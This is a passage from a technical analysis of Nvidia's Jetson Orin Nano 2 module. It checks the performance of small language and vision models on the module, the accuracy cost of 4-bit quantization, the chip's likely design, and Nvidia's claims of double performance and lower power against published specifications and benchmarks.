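Embedl, a company that optimizes models for small devices, released a 4-bit version of Cosmos-Reason2-2B in February 2026. Embedl's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B-W4A16* (2026) reports that the original model ran out of memory on the Orin Nano Super, while the 4-bit version generated 56 tokens per second from a text prompt and 42 from a single image. With six frames of video, it generated 50 tokens per second at 854×480 and 31 at 1920×1080.

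An article by AI Productivity gives a much lower speed of 16 to 17 tokens per second and a memory figure of about 5.8 GB. It attributes the work to Nvidia and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face's tutorial, *Deploying Open Source Vision Language Models (VLM) on Jetson* (2026), includes neither figure and uses 8-bit weights rather than 4-bit ones.

The speed is probably a mistake. Embedl measured 17.4 milliseconds per token, and someone may have read this as 17 tokens per second. A 2-billion-parameter model should also be much faster than Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 19 tokens per second on the same module.

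The 5.8 GB figure is more plausible, but it may have little to do with how much memory the model needs. Embedl's instructions use vLLM, an inference program that reserves a fixed share of memory when it starts. Their example sets the share to 75%, and 75% of 7.6 GB is 5.7 GB. Nvidia's figure of 2.2 GB with llama.cpp is a better guide for fitting other software alongside the model.

Embedl's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B-W4A16-Edge2* (2026) includes a description of a video that the model generated on an Orin Nano Super. The video shows an animated skeleton in a kitchen, and the description gives the events in the correct order: the figure faces a refrigerator, it reaches out with its right hand and opens the door, and the shelves come into view. A home robot could use such descriptions to keep track of what someone is doing, but one good example doesn't show how often the model makes mistakes.

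The model is too slow to follow live video frame by frame. In Embedl's test, it took 5.1 seconds to generate a 256-token description of a low-resolution clip. The first token came after 0.15 seconds at low resolution and 0.65 seconds at 1920×1080. These first-token times may be too low, because they hardly changed when the number of frames doubled. Embedl averaged ten runs after five warm-up runs, and the software may have reused work from earlier runs, which it could not do when a robot sees a scene for the first time.

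Nvidia's own February tutorial also sets low limits for the Orin Nano Super: 256 tokens of context and two video frames. A reader commented that this was too little for images and that, even with better settings, the model left no room for ROS 2, the software that many robots run on. Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos Reason2 Models on Jetson* later raised the limit to 768 tokens, of which a single image takes up 500 to 600, leaving enough for a few sentences. It also advises analyzing at most one frame in 60, or one every two seconds at 30 frames per second.

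Both tutorials use vLLM. The Reachy Mini assistant uses llama.cpp instead and has about 3 GB to spare, so the reader's conclusion that a robot needs a second Jetson or more memory seems too pessimistic.

Nvidia has since released a successor, Cosmos 3 Edge. Jetson AI Lab reports that the 2.4-billion-parameter part that interprets images and video runs on an 8 GB Orin Nano even at 16 bits. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 4.8 GB.

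### Do small models match the largest models of 2025?

Demaitre reports that Talla said in the press briefing that frontier models had 600 billion or 1 trillion parameters a year earlier. Talla said Nvidia could now bring "that level of accuracy" down to the Orin Nano 2.

Nvidia's evidence is a chart in its September guide that plots models' sizes against their scores on the Intelligence Index, a combination of tests run by the independent company Artificial Analysis. The chart supports a version of the claim. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, matching the medium reasoning setting of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, matching GPT-5's low setting.

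Even at this size, the claim has two problems. Both models did much worse than GPT-5 on a test that rewards correct facts and penalizes made-up ones, scoring -42 and -45 against GPT-5's -10. Artificial Analysis attributes this to their size, since a model with fewer parameters can store less knowledge. GPT-5 at its medium setting was also not the best model of 2025, since GPT-5.2, released that December, scored 51 at its highest setting.

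The gap is far wider for models that fit in 8 GB. Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Reasoning)* (2026) and Dataconomy's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026) reproduce Artificial Analysis's results for two of them. The table compares these two models with the larger ones on the index and on two of its tests. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions, and TerminalBench Hard contains tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. A dash means these sources give no score.

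| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Intelligence Index | Humanity's Last Exam | TerminalBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | Size not published | 42 | – | – |
| GPT-5 (low) | Size not published | 39 | 18% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15 GB | 39 | 23% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B, July 2025 | 118 GB | 30 | – | – |
| Qwen3 235B, original | 118 GB | 20 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B, with reasoning | 4 GB | 18.8 | 3.7% | – |
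| Gemma 4 E4B, without reasoning | 4 GB | 14.8 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 2 GB | 14.7 | 4.8% | 6.8% |

(Dataconomy prints Nemotron's 4.8% as "48%", having lost the decimal point.)

Gemma 4 E4B nearly matches the original version of Qwen3 235B, Alibaba's flagship open model of early 2025, despite having about a thirtieth as many parameters. But the July 2025 update of Qwen3 235B scored 11 points more than E4B, and it was less than half the size of the models Talla had in mind. His claim about the Orin Nano 2 is therefore false for general ability.

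The claim is closer to the truth in mathematics. Intelligibberish (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which needs about 2 GB at 4 bits, scored 81.3% on AIME 2025, an American high-school competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 12%. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and does not reason at length before it answers, so this is not a comparison with the best models of 2025.

The small models' progress is clearer in a comparison with Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in March 2025. It needs over 17 GB at 4 bits, so it has never fit on an Orin Nano. These scores come from Google DeepMind:

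| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 67.6% | 60.0% | 69.4% | 77.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4% | 43.4% | 58.6% | 78.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 20.8% | 37.5% | 42.5% | 77.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1% | 44.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| Questions about images (MMMU Pro) | 49.7% | 44.2% | 52.6% | 69.1% |

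E4B beat the older and much larger model on every test that Google reports for both. Its lead is large in mathematics, science and programming but only 3 percentage points on images, which matter more for most robots.

Some of the improvement comes from reasoning, since Google ran Gemma 3 without it. Reasoning is slow on a small computer because the model writes out its working before it answers. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Gemma 4 31B used 5.5 times as many tokens with reasoning as without it. On an Orin Nano Super, a model with 2 GB of weights would need over three minutes to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, even at the highest speed the memory allows. That delay may be acceptable when a robot is planning its day, but not when it needs to avoid an obstacle.

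Without reasoning, E4B still scored 54.9% on graduate-level science questions, according to Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Non-reasoning)*. That is well above Gemma 3 27B's 42.4%, so much of the gain must come from better training.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is a much bigger step up, scoring 79% on the science questions compared with 59% for E4B. Unsloth recommends 7 to 8 GB for it at 4 bits, which is too much for an 8 GB Jetson that also has to run an operating system. A customer who needs that accuracy would have to pay $999 for a 16 GB Orin NX instead of $399 for an Orin Nano.

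### What 4-bit weights cost in accuracy

Developers usually publish scores for a model at its original precision, so the 4-bit version on a Jetson may score slightly lower. The loss is small for large models. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on the Intelligence Index with 4-bit weights and 48.2 at full precision. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA has just released the first Nemotron 3.5 model* (2026) reports that the 31.6-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning also lost very little.

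Neither model fits in 8 GB, and a small model may lose more accuracy because it has fewer weights to make up for rounding errors. Nvidia says 8-bit weights often reduce accuracy by less than 1%, and suggests going back to them if 4 bits are inadequate for difficult reasoning or writing code. On an Orin Nano, that would double the memory needed for weights and halve the maximum speed, so a developer might do better with a smaller model at 8 bits, or might have to accept the errors.

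Developers have two main ways to limit the accuracy lost to rounding. They can leave the model's most sensitive layers at 16 bits, as Embedl did with its second version of Cosmos Reason2-2B. Embedl, which sells optimization services, reports "almost no accuracy drop" for that version. Developers can also simulate the rounding during training so that the model learns to cope with it. Google did this for the versions described in *Gemma 4 QAT models*, and got Gemma 4 E2B down to 1 GB in a special format for mobile devices.

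## August 2026: the new chip inside the module

The Orin Nano 2 has no more memory than its predecessor, so it can't hold larger models. It should run the same models faster, because Nvidia has designed a new chip for it. The chip has more processor cores, faster memory and a hardware video encoder, but its graphics processor still uses Nvidia's Ampere architecture, introduced in 2020.

Nvidia has announced only part of the specification, so some of the missing details in the table come from ServeTheHome and JetsonHacks' *Jetson Orin Nano 2*. The table also includes the 16 GB Orin NX, a more expensive module in the same physical format.

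| | Orin Nano Super | Orin Nano 2 | Orin NX 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores (Arm Cortex-A78 family) | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Graphics cores (CUDA) | 1,024 | 1,024 or 1,536 | 1,024 |
| Tensor Cores | 32 | 32 or 48 | 32 |
| Peak speed, graphics processor only | 67 TOPS | 78 TOPS | 77 TOPS |
| Peak speed as Nvidia advertises it | 67 TOPS | 78 TOPS | 157 TOPS |
| Highest graphics clock | 1,020 MHz | Not published | 1,173 MHz |
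| Memory | 8 GB LPDDR5 | 8 GB LPDDR5X | 16 GB LPDDR5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 102 GB/s | 120 GB/s | 102 GB/s |
| Power range | 7–25 W | 15–40 W | 10–40 W |
| Hardware video encoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| PCI Express (for solid-state drives and other add-ons) | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Generation 4 |

By the bandwidth rule, the faster memory raises the maximum speed of a model with 2 GB of weights from 51 to 60 tokens per second. PCI Express 4 doubles the speed of the connection to a solid-state drive, to about 8 GB/s over four lanes. Models will load faster, but the connection is still only a fifteenth as fast as the memory, so running a model with part of it on the drive will remain slow.

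The encoder restores a feature that the entry-level line lost in 2023. It compresses video so that the main processor doesn't have to, and JetsonHacks lists its capacity as eight simultaneous 1080p streams at 30 frames per second.

### The Orin NX at 77 and 157 TOPS

Nvidia rates the 16 GB Orin NX at 157 TOPS, while ServeTheHome lists it at 77. Both figures are correct: *NVIDIA Unveils the Jetson Orin Nano Super* explains that the graphics processor supplies 77 TOPS and separate circuits called deep learning accelerators supply the rest. The 16 GB module has two accelerators, which together add 80 TOPS. The 8 GB Orin NX, which Nvidia rates at 117 TOPS, has one accelerator, and the Orin Nano Super has none.

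Language models normally run on the graphics processor, so 77 is the better figure to compare for them. The accelerators are more useful for conventional vision networks, such as one that looks for people in every frame.

On that measure the Orin Nano 2 matches a module that now costs $999, and its memory is faster, so it should generate text faster than the Orin NX if the model fits in 8 GB. *NVIDIA unveils Jetson Orin Nano 2, bringing performance and efficiency upgrades* (Dakić, 2026) reports that the 40-watt mode is mainly for Orin NX customers who want a cheaper module. They would lose the accelerators and, if they have the 16 GB version, half their memory. Nvidia hasn't announced the price, so it isn't clear how much they would save.

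### Evidence that the chip is new

The memory is the best evidence that the Orin Nano 2 has a new chip. It is LPDDR5X, a faster extension of LPDDR5 that a chip needs specially designed circuits to support. No earlier Orin product supported it, and Nvidia had finished designing the original chip years before. Most of the other specifications could also be those of an old Orin chip with a few more parts switched on.

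Nvidia has also confirmed that the chip is "brand new", according to Dakić. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia described the design at a press briefing. Nvidia has not named the chip.

At the briefing, Nvidia attributed much of the performance gain to "architecture and microarchitecture" improvements in the graphics processor. Architecture here means which units the processor has and how they are arranged, and microarchitecture means how each unit works internally. Nvidia has not said what it changed, but it claims that performance doubles with only a 16% rise in peak speed because the Tensor Cores now get much closer to their theoretical peak on real models.

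The first Orin Nano uses the large chip from the AGX Orin rather than one of its own. That chip has 12 processor cores, 2,048 CUDA cores and a 256-bit memory connection. On the Orin Nano, Nvidia switches off half of each, along with the deep learning accelerators. TechPowerUp's *Jetson Orin Nano 8 GB* identifies the graphics processor as the AGX Orin's, with 1,024 of its 2,048 cores enabled.

Disabling parts of the old chip lets Nvidia sell chips that have a manufacturing defect in one of those parts. But once it runs out of defective chips, it has to disable parts that work. ServeTheHome considers the old chip expensive to make for such a cheap module. One of the site's readers puts the chip's area at 448 square millimeters, compared with about 200 for a related chip in the Nintendo Switch 2 games console. The new chip's size is unknown, but if it is also about 200 square millimeters, Nvidia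 could get more than twice as many from each silicon wafer. Cost may therefore have been a reason to design it.

### How many graphics cores?

JetsonHacks and Premio's *What Is NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2?* both list 1,536 CUDA cores for the Orin Nano 2. Premio makes industrial computers and plans to use the module. ServeTheHome gives the same number with a question mark and reports 32 Tensor Cores. Earlier Orin modules with 32 Tensor Cores have 1,024 CUDA cores.

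The numbers of CUDA cores and Tensor Cores are linked because an Nvidia graphics processor consists of repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Nvidia describes the first Orin Nano as having eight blocks with a total of 1,024 CUDA cores and 32 Tensor Cores, or 128 and 4 per block. The new chip would need 12 such blocks to reach 1,536 CUDA cores, which would give it 48 Tensor Cores.

The advertised peak of 78 TOPS shows how fast the chip would have to run in each case:

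clock speed = peak operations per second ÷ (Tensor Cores × operations per core per tick)

The missing number can be calculated from Nvidia's data sheet for the 64 GB AGX Orin, whose graphics processor reaches 170 TOPS with 64 Tensor Cores at 1.3 GHz. That is about 2,048 operations per core per clock cycle, counting sparsity. The same rate correctly gives 67 TOPS for the Orin Nano Super and 77 for the graphics processor in the Orin NX.

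| | 32 Tensor Cores | 48 Tensor Cores |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores, in the usual arrangement | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| Clock speed needed for 78 TOPS | 1.19 GHz | 0.79 GHz |
| Compared with the Orin Nano Super | 17% higher | 22% lower |

Both clock speeds are realistic. The Orin NX already runs at 1.17 GHz with a 40-watt limit, and the original Orin Nano ran at well under 0.79 GHz before the Super update.

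The core count doesn't affect peak speed, which Nvidia has fixed at 78 TOPS, but it could make a large difference to power. The power a chip uses for computing rises with the number of active cores, the clock speed and the square of the voltage. Cores multiplied by clock speed is the same in both columns, so the design with the lower voltage would use less power for computing. A slower clock usually allows a lower voltage. If 0.79 GHz needed 15% less voltage than 1.19 GHz, for example, the 48-core design would use about 28% less power for the same work. Some of that saving would be lost because a larger chip leaks more current.

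If the new module has 48 Tensor Cores, part of its efficiency could come from running more cores at a lower clock speed. If it has 32, the clock would be higher than before, and nearly all of the improvement in the graphics processor would have to come from changes that Nvidia hasn't explained. ServeTheHome argues that these changes must go beyond adding units, because extra units would show up in the TOPS figure. That is true only if the clock speed stayed about the same, since 50% more cores at a 22% lower clock would raise peak speed by just 17%.

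Both reports could also be correct if Nvidia changed the blocks themselves. Eight blocks, each with 192 CUDA cores and 4 Tensor Cores, would give 1,536 CUDA cores and 32 Tensor Cores in total. No earlier Orin module has this arrangement, but it would raise the peak speed of the CUDA cores by about 75%, compared with 17% in the other two cases. That would help with work that doesn't use the Tensor Cores, such as preparing camera images.

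More sources give 1,536, but they may all have taken it from the same Nvidia material. JetsonHacks' table also contains at least one mistake, since it lists 512 CUDA cores for the 8 GB Orin NX, which has 1,024. Nvidia's specifications page for the Orin range could settle the question, but on 6 November 2026 it still had no column for the Orin Nano 2. A data sheet that gave either the Tensor Core count or the maximum clock speed would also be enough to settle it.

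### The number formats that Ampere lacks

Nvidia's newer graphics processors can calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, known as FP8 and FP4. These formats pack their values more closely near zero, where most of a model's weights lie, whereas integer formats space them evenly. ServeTheHome points out that Ampere supports neither format, and that FP4 could double the Tensor Cores' peak speed compared with 8-bit numbers.

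The Orin Nano 2 can still run models with 4-bit weights, as the Orin Nano Super does. The weights stay at 4 bits in memory, and the graphics processor converts them to a larger format just before it multiplies them. This saves memory and bandwidth but does not speed up the arithmetic.

The lack of FP4 slows decode only a little, because memory bandwidth limits decode speed, but it slows prefill more. A chip with FP4 would therefore help a robot that has to interpret a new camera image before it can answer, which is the kind of work Nvidia is promoting the module for.

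The missing formats also make Nvidia's product comparisons misleading. An Nvidia page for student customers lists the Orin Nano Super at 67 TOPS and the AGX Thor, which has a newer Blackwell graphics processor, at 2,070 trillion FP4 operations per second. These figures differ 31-fold, but the difference would be about 15-fold if both were for 8-bit operations.

### Why Nvidia stayed with Ampere

Nvidia has not explained why it built a new chip on a six-year-old architecture, but the most likely reason is cost. ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia already has Orin's circuit designs ready for Samsung's 8-nanometer manufacturing process, which Samsung uses to make the original chip. Thor's designs are for TSMC's 4- and 3-nanometer processes, where demand is heavy and a small Blackwell chip would have had to compete for capacity with far more profitable AI chips. Moving Blackwell to Samsung's older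 process would have required redesigning much of it.

Nvidia also lacked a newer chip of the right size. It had planned to follow Orin in about 2024 with a chip called Atlan, but canceled it in 2022. Thor took over part of Atlan's role but has so far been too large and expensive for an entry-level module. ServeTheHome suggests that Nvidia may have started the new Orin chip in response, since four years is more than enough time to develop one, but there is no direct evidence for this.

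Staying with Ampere also helps customers, because their existing software should carry over. Nvidia has to maintain that software anyway, since it promised to supply the older Orin modules until 2032.

### Is it the Nintendo Switch 2's chip?

Soon after the announcement, two readers of ServeTheHome suggested that Nvidia had reused the chip it makes for Nintendo's Switch 2, released in June 2025. This is speculation, but the two chips are very similar. Both have eight Cortex-A78 processor cores and support LPDDR5X memory, and the console's graphics processor has 1,536 CUDA cores, the same number that JetsonHacks and Premio list for the Orin Nano 2. heise online's *Switch 2* describes an analysis of a dismantled console, which found a chip marked T239, a smaller relative of Orin made on Samsung's 8-nanometer process. One of the readers also noted that photographs of the T239 show connections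 the console does not seem to use.

ServeTheHome doubts the idea. A Jetson module needs an Ethernet controller, many camera inputs and general-purpose pins for sensors and motors. Nobody has seen these in the T239, and they would waste space in a games console's chip. ServeTheHome thinks Nvidia more likely designed the two chips at around the same time, with some shared features.

JetsonHacks objects that the processor cores are different. Jetson chips use the Cortex-A78AE, a version for cars and robots that is meant to finish a task within a predictable time, which matters when a robot's motors need a command every few milliseconds. The Switch 2 uses the consumer version, the A78C. But the published specifications for the Orin Nano 2 list only "Cortex-A78", so JetsonHacks seems to be assuming that the new chip follows the rest of the range.

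Nvidia's description of the chip as "brand new" is harder to reconcile with the theory, since the console chip had already been on sale for over a year. ServeTheHome also reports 32 Tensor Cores, whereas 1,536 CUDA cores normally come with 48. A related design seems more plausible than an identical chip.

ServeTheHome sees the new chip as a sign that the robotics market has become large enough to justify the cost of its own chip, whereas earlier Jetson modules shared theirs with products such as cars. But if Nvidia adapted much of the design from the Switch 2, the console business covered part of the development cost, and the new chip is weaker evidence of demand from robot makers.

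### Replacing the module in an existing product

Nvidia presents the Orin Nano 2 as a drop-in replacement, and JetsonHacks lists it with the same 69.6 by 45 millimeter board and 260-pin connector as the Orin Nano and Orin NX. Premio plans to offer the new module in two series of rugged computers that already accept those two modules. Antmicro, an engineering company that designs open-source carrier boards for Jetson, is offering to help customers move existing products to the Orin Nano 2.

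Two modules can fit the same connector but use some of its pins differently, as customers found when they moved from the Jetson Nano to the Orin Nano. A reply in *Request for Confirmation*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that the existing Orin Nano and Orin NX modules are pin-to-pin compatible, but it does not cover the Orin Nano 2.

According to JetsonHacks' table, the new module has one four-lane PCI Express connection and two single-lane ones, while the older modules have one four-lane and three single-lane. If the table is right, a carrier board that uses all four of the older connections, perhaps for a drive, a Wi-Fi card and two extra network ports, would lose one device with the new module. Manufacturers of such boards should check the pin list before they commit to it.

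Demaitre reports that Nvidia's existing Jetson software can run on the Orin Nano 2. Programs written for Ampere should need little or no rewriting, but manufacturers will probably have to install a new version of JetPack that supports the chip, then retest their products.

Power is the other possible obstacle, though carrier boards and heat sinks built for an Orin NX at 40 watts should handle the new module at full speed. The Orin Nano Super can run in a 7-watt mode, but the announced range for the Orin Nano 2 starts at 15 watts, so a battery-powered camera that depends on the 7-watt mode may have to keep the old module.

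## Checking the claims of double performance and 40% less power

Nvidia's two claims apply to different power modes, so a customer can't have both at once. The 40% power saving is plausible, though it compares power limits, not measured power. Doubled performance is plausible for reading prompts, analyzing images and running some small language models, but memory bandwidth limits the speedup to about 1.6 times when a model with 8 billion parameters generates one token at a time.

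The checks in this section are calculations from published specifications and tests of the predecessor. As of early December 2026, nobody outside Nvidia appears to have published measurements of the Orin Nano 2, and the coverage consists of launch reports.

### What each claim compares

According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia bases the 40% power saving on a comparison of the new module in its 15-watt mode with the Orin Nano Super in its 25-watt mode. It bases the doubled performance on a comparison of the new module at 40 watts with the Super at 25 watts.

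| | Orin Nano Super, 25 W | Orin Nano 2, 15 W | Orin Nano 2, 40 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed claimed (Super = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Power limit (Super = 1) | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Speed per watt | 1 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Energy per token | 100% | 60% | 80% |

At matched speed, the new module is 1.67 times as efficient as the old one. When each module runs at full power, the advantage shrinks to 1.25 times. Going from 15 to 40 watts multiplies the new module's power by 2.7 but only doubles its speed, so each token takes a third more energy.

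Many customers will want to know how much speed they gain at the power they use now, but Nvidia hasn't said. We can roughly estimate the gain at 25 watts by drawing a straight line between the two claims. The new module matches the Super's speed at 15 watts and doubles it at 40, so at 25 it would run about 1.4 times as fast as the Super.

The gain at 15 watts is similar. *Tiny LLM Benchmark*, a summary of a Reddit user's tests, reports that the Super is 36 to 47% faster in its 25-watt mode than in its 15-watt mode. If the new module at 15 watts matches the Super at 25 watts, it is about 1.4 times as fast as the Super at 15 watts. The summary misstates the Super's memory bandwidth, so its figures call for some caution, but Nvidia's tests before and after the Super update suggest a similar range.

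A gain of 1.4 times at equal power is good for a module of the same size and memory, but it is well short of double. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant for most upgrades, since Dakić reports that Nvidia doesn't expect owners of the Super to use the higher power modes.

### Power limits and measured power

A module often draws less power than its power mode allows. *LazyWeights* measured the Super's energy use and time per token in its uncapped mode. Dividing the energy by the time gives the average power. With the program llama.cpp, Mistral 7B used 1.78 joules and 83 milliseconds per token, or about 21 watts. SmolLM 1.7B, in its most compressed version, drew about 16 watts.

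The 40% figure looks like a comparison of power limits, since 15 watts is exactly 40% less than 25. If the new module drew its full 15 watts and matched the Super's speed, the saving would be about 30% for Mistral 7B and about 5% for SmolLM. The saving could reach 40% or more, since the new module may draw less than its limit too.

For very small models, the power limits are almost no guide to actual power use. *Tiny LLM Benchmark* reports that models with up to 1.2 billion parameters draw roughly 5 to 8 watts in the Super's 25-watt mode, though its figures for tokens per joule imply 7 to 10 watts. Either way, such models already draw well under 15 watts on the old module.

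JetsonHacks attributes part of the saving to the newer LPDDR5X memory, but most of it would have to come from the new chip. *LazyWeights* puts the energy for reading from the Super's memory at 90.5 trillionths of a joule per byte, or about 9 watts at the full 102 GB/s. Even memory that used no energy would therefore save less than the 10 watts Nvidia claims, and in practice the Super reads more slowly than the full rate.

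### Where a doubling could come from

The specifications alone don't support a doubling. Peak arithmetic throughput rises 16%, from 67 to 78 TOPS, and memory bandwidth rises 18%, from 102 to 120 GB/s. The 78 TOPS is about double only the original Orin Nano's 40 TOPS, although StorageReview describes it as "effectively doubling" the predecessor's throughput.

Nvidia attributes the doubling to improved Tensor Cores and higher memory bandwidth. It told Dakić that performance doubles in "real-world tasks" and that the two chips' TOPS figures aren't directly comparable, because more of the new chip's peak is usable in practice. The new chip's peak is only 16% higher, so to double performance it would have to deliver 1.72 times as much performance per advertised TOPS.

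To show how the claim of double performance could be true, JetsonHacks lists the faster memory, the reported increase in CUDA cores, two more CPU cores and the 40-watt limit. The faster memory accounts for at most 18%. Extra CUDA cores help with work outside the Tensor Cores, but the 78 TOPS already includes any Tensor Cores added with them. The higher power limit better explains the gains on models that made the Super slow down to stay within its power budget, as Gemma 2 9B probably did.

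All these explanations require the Super to leave much of its capacity unused. The new module has 1.18 times the Super's bandwidth, so it can double the speed of a bandwidth-limited task only if the Super uses less than 59% of its own bandwidth (1.18 / 2 = 0.59). For a task limited by arithmetic, the Super must use less than 58% of its peak arithmetic throughput.

Bi and colleagues measured 59.4 GB/s and 9.56 trillion 16-bit operations per second for simple matrix operations on the Super, which is 58% of its advertised bandwidth and 56% of its advertised arithmetic speed. Both are just under the thresholds, so doubling them would require nearly all of the new module's theoretical peak. However, the Super's real bandwidth limit must be higher than their figure, because Llama 3.1 8B reads about 76 GB/s on the Super.

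Nvidia's previous claim of doubled performance is a reason for caution. When it extended the Super update to production modules, Nvidia advertised "up to 2x" performance and, at the end of the same article, a "2x boost". Of the 71 results it published across four modules, 3 reached 2x. The median for the 8 GB Orin Nano was 1.57x. In the August announcement, Nvidia claims double the performance without "up to" and doesn't name the model, software or settings.

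### Writing text

Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits requires reading about 4 GB from memory for every token, so the Orin Nano 2's bandwidth of 120 GB/s allows at most about 30 tokens per second. The Super generated 19.1 tokens per second in Nvidia's tests, so the new board can run this model at most about 1.6 times as fast, however good its Tensor Cores are.

The same calculation for the other language models that Nvidia tested gives very different limits:

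| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Measured on the Super (tokens per second) | Limit at 120 GB/s (tokens per second) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.6 GB | 9.2 | 26 | 2.8 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0 GB | 19.1 | 30 | 1.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.8 GB | 21.8 | 32 | 1.4 times |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 1.9 GB | 38.1 | 63 | 1.7 times |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.6 GB | 43.1 | 75 | 1.7 times |
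| Gemma 2 2B | 1.3 GB | 35.0 | 92 | 2.6 times |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.85 GB | 64.5 | 141 | 2.2 times |

Four of the seven models can't double their performance. The table assumes that every weight takes exactly 4 bits, that the model reads nothing else, and that it produces one token each time it reads its weights. The first two assumptions favor Nvidia's claim, because real 4-bit files use more than 4 bits per weight and the model must also read a cache during a long conversation.

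No module uses 100% of its memory bandwidth. The best evidence of what is practical comes from the 8 GB Orin NX, which ran Llama 3.1 8B at 23.1 tokens per second, about 91% of the limit set by its bandwidth. At the same percentage, the Orin Nano 2 would reach 27 tokens per second, 1.4 times the Orin Nano Super's speed.

Using 40 watts to run an 8-billion-parameter model for conversation would be wasteful. At 27 tokens per second, a module drawing the full 40 watts would use about 1.5 joules per token, compared with 1.3 for a Super drawing its full 25 watts. The module would probably draw less than 40 watts, because its processor would spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, but a customer who mainly wants to run such a model should still try a lower-power mode first.

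Of the three models that could double in theory, SmolLM2 is the least likely to, because it would need 91% of the new bandwidth and reached only 58% on the Orin NX. Gemma 2 2B would need about 76% and Gemma 2 9B about 71%. Both are realistic if the new graphics processor removes whatever slowed these models down on the Super.

There is good evidence that the processor slows some models down. *LazyWeights* compared two compressed versions of Phi-3-mini in llama.cpp on the Super. One file was 5% smaller than the other but took 26% longer per token. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the smaller file would have been faster. It was probably slower because its format takes the processor more work to unpack. A more efficient graphics processor could speed up that step even with the same memory.

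### Reading prompts and images

Prefill has more room for improvement because the Super uses little of its peak arithmetic speed. Bi and colleagues measured 1,203 prompt tokens per second with Qwen2.5 1.5B at 8 bits. At two operations per weight for each token, that is about 3.6 trillion operations per second, roughly a fifth of the Super's 16-bit peak of 17 trillion. If the new module's 16-bit peak also rises 16%, to nearly 20 trillion, it could double the prefill speed using about 37% of that peak.

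Image analysis is similar. In Nvidia's tests, the Super processed 158 images per second with a standard vision transformer that has 86 million weights and splits each image into 196 patches. Each image takes about 34 billion operations, so the Super performed 5.4 trillion per second, or 32% of its peak. To double that rate, the Orin Nano 2 would need to reach about 54% of its own peak, which is demanding but possible, since plain matrix multiplication reaches 56% on the old chip.

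The speed of some image models depends on memory instead. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) examined segmentation, in which a model outlines each object in an image. The researchers redesigned the final stage of such a model to move less data. This made that stage 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on a workstation graphics card with 448 GB/s of memory bandwidth, but 2.4 to 4.7 times as fast on an Orin Nano with 68 GB/s. Slow memory was evidently limiting the original design on the Orin Nano. The researchers suspect that the Orin Nano's cache, the fast memory inside the chip, also contributed, since it is half the size of the workstation card's. Nvidia hasn't disclosed the size of the new chip's cache, but if it is larger, such models could gain more than the 18% from faster memory.

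Most robot tasks mix prefill and decode, so the overall speedup depends on the length of the answer. Suppose a robot's model reads 600 tokens, mostly from one image, at 320 tokens per second and then writes at 16 per second, about what the Super achieves with a 4-billion-parameter model. If the new module read twice as fast and wrote 1.4 times as fast, a 30-token answer would take 2.3 seconds instead of 3.8, or about 1.6 times as fast overall. A 300-token answer would be only a little over 1.4 times as fast.

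This also leaves some doubt about what Nvidia doubled. Electronic Design reports that the claim is about tokens per second, which usually means the speed of generating text. But developers also measure prefill in tokens per second, and doubling that speed would be much easier.

### Speculative decoding and other software

The limits in the table don't apply to speculative decoding, which can produce more than one token each time the model reads its weights. *LazyWeights* tested a version that takes its guesses from phrases already in the text, so it needs no second model. It produced 1.7 to 2.4 tokens per pass and made models on the Super 1.3 to 2 times as fast.

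With speculative decoding, Llama 3.1 8B could easily run more than twice as fast on the new module as it did on the Super. Doubling the speed would take 38 tokens per second, or only 1.4 tokens per pass at 27 passes per second. But the Super can use speculative decoding too, so if a test turned it on only for the new module, part of the measured speedup would come from software.

Even if both modules use speculative decoding, the new one might gain more from it. Checking eight tokens at once takes more arithmetic than producing one, and *LazyWeights* found that an eight-token pass with Phi-3 took about 52 milliseconds on the Super, compared with 31 for an ordinary token. Better Tensor Cores should reduce that extra time.

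The benefit also depends on how predictable the text is. In Nvidia's tests on larger Jetsons, Qwen3.8 27B with speculative decoding generated 28 to 34 tokens per second, depending on the type of task, such as writing or summarizing.

Ordinary software changes can have almost as large an effect. *LazyWeights* reports that SmolLM 1.7B took 23.7 milliseconds per token on the same Super in llama.cpp and 15.3 in the paper's own program, with a similar loss of accuracy from compression. That is a 55% gain in speed without speculative decoding or new hardware. If Nvidia compared the new module running 2026 software with the results it published for the Super in 2024, part of the doubling may have come from the software.

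### Talla's figure for Nemotron Nano

The only absolute speed from the launch is one that Talla gave. Electronic Design reports that he put the Orin Nano 2 at more than 20 tokens per second on Nemotron Nano, one of Nvidia's small language models. He may have meant Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which Nvidia released in March 2026. Three sources give speeds for that model on the Super or the 8 GB Orin Nano:

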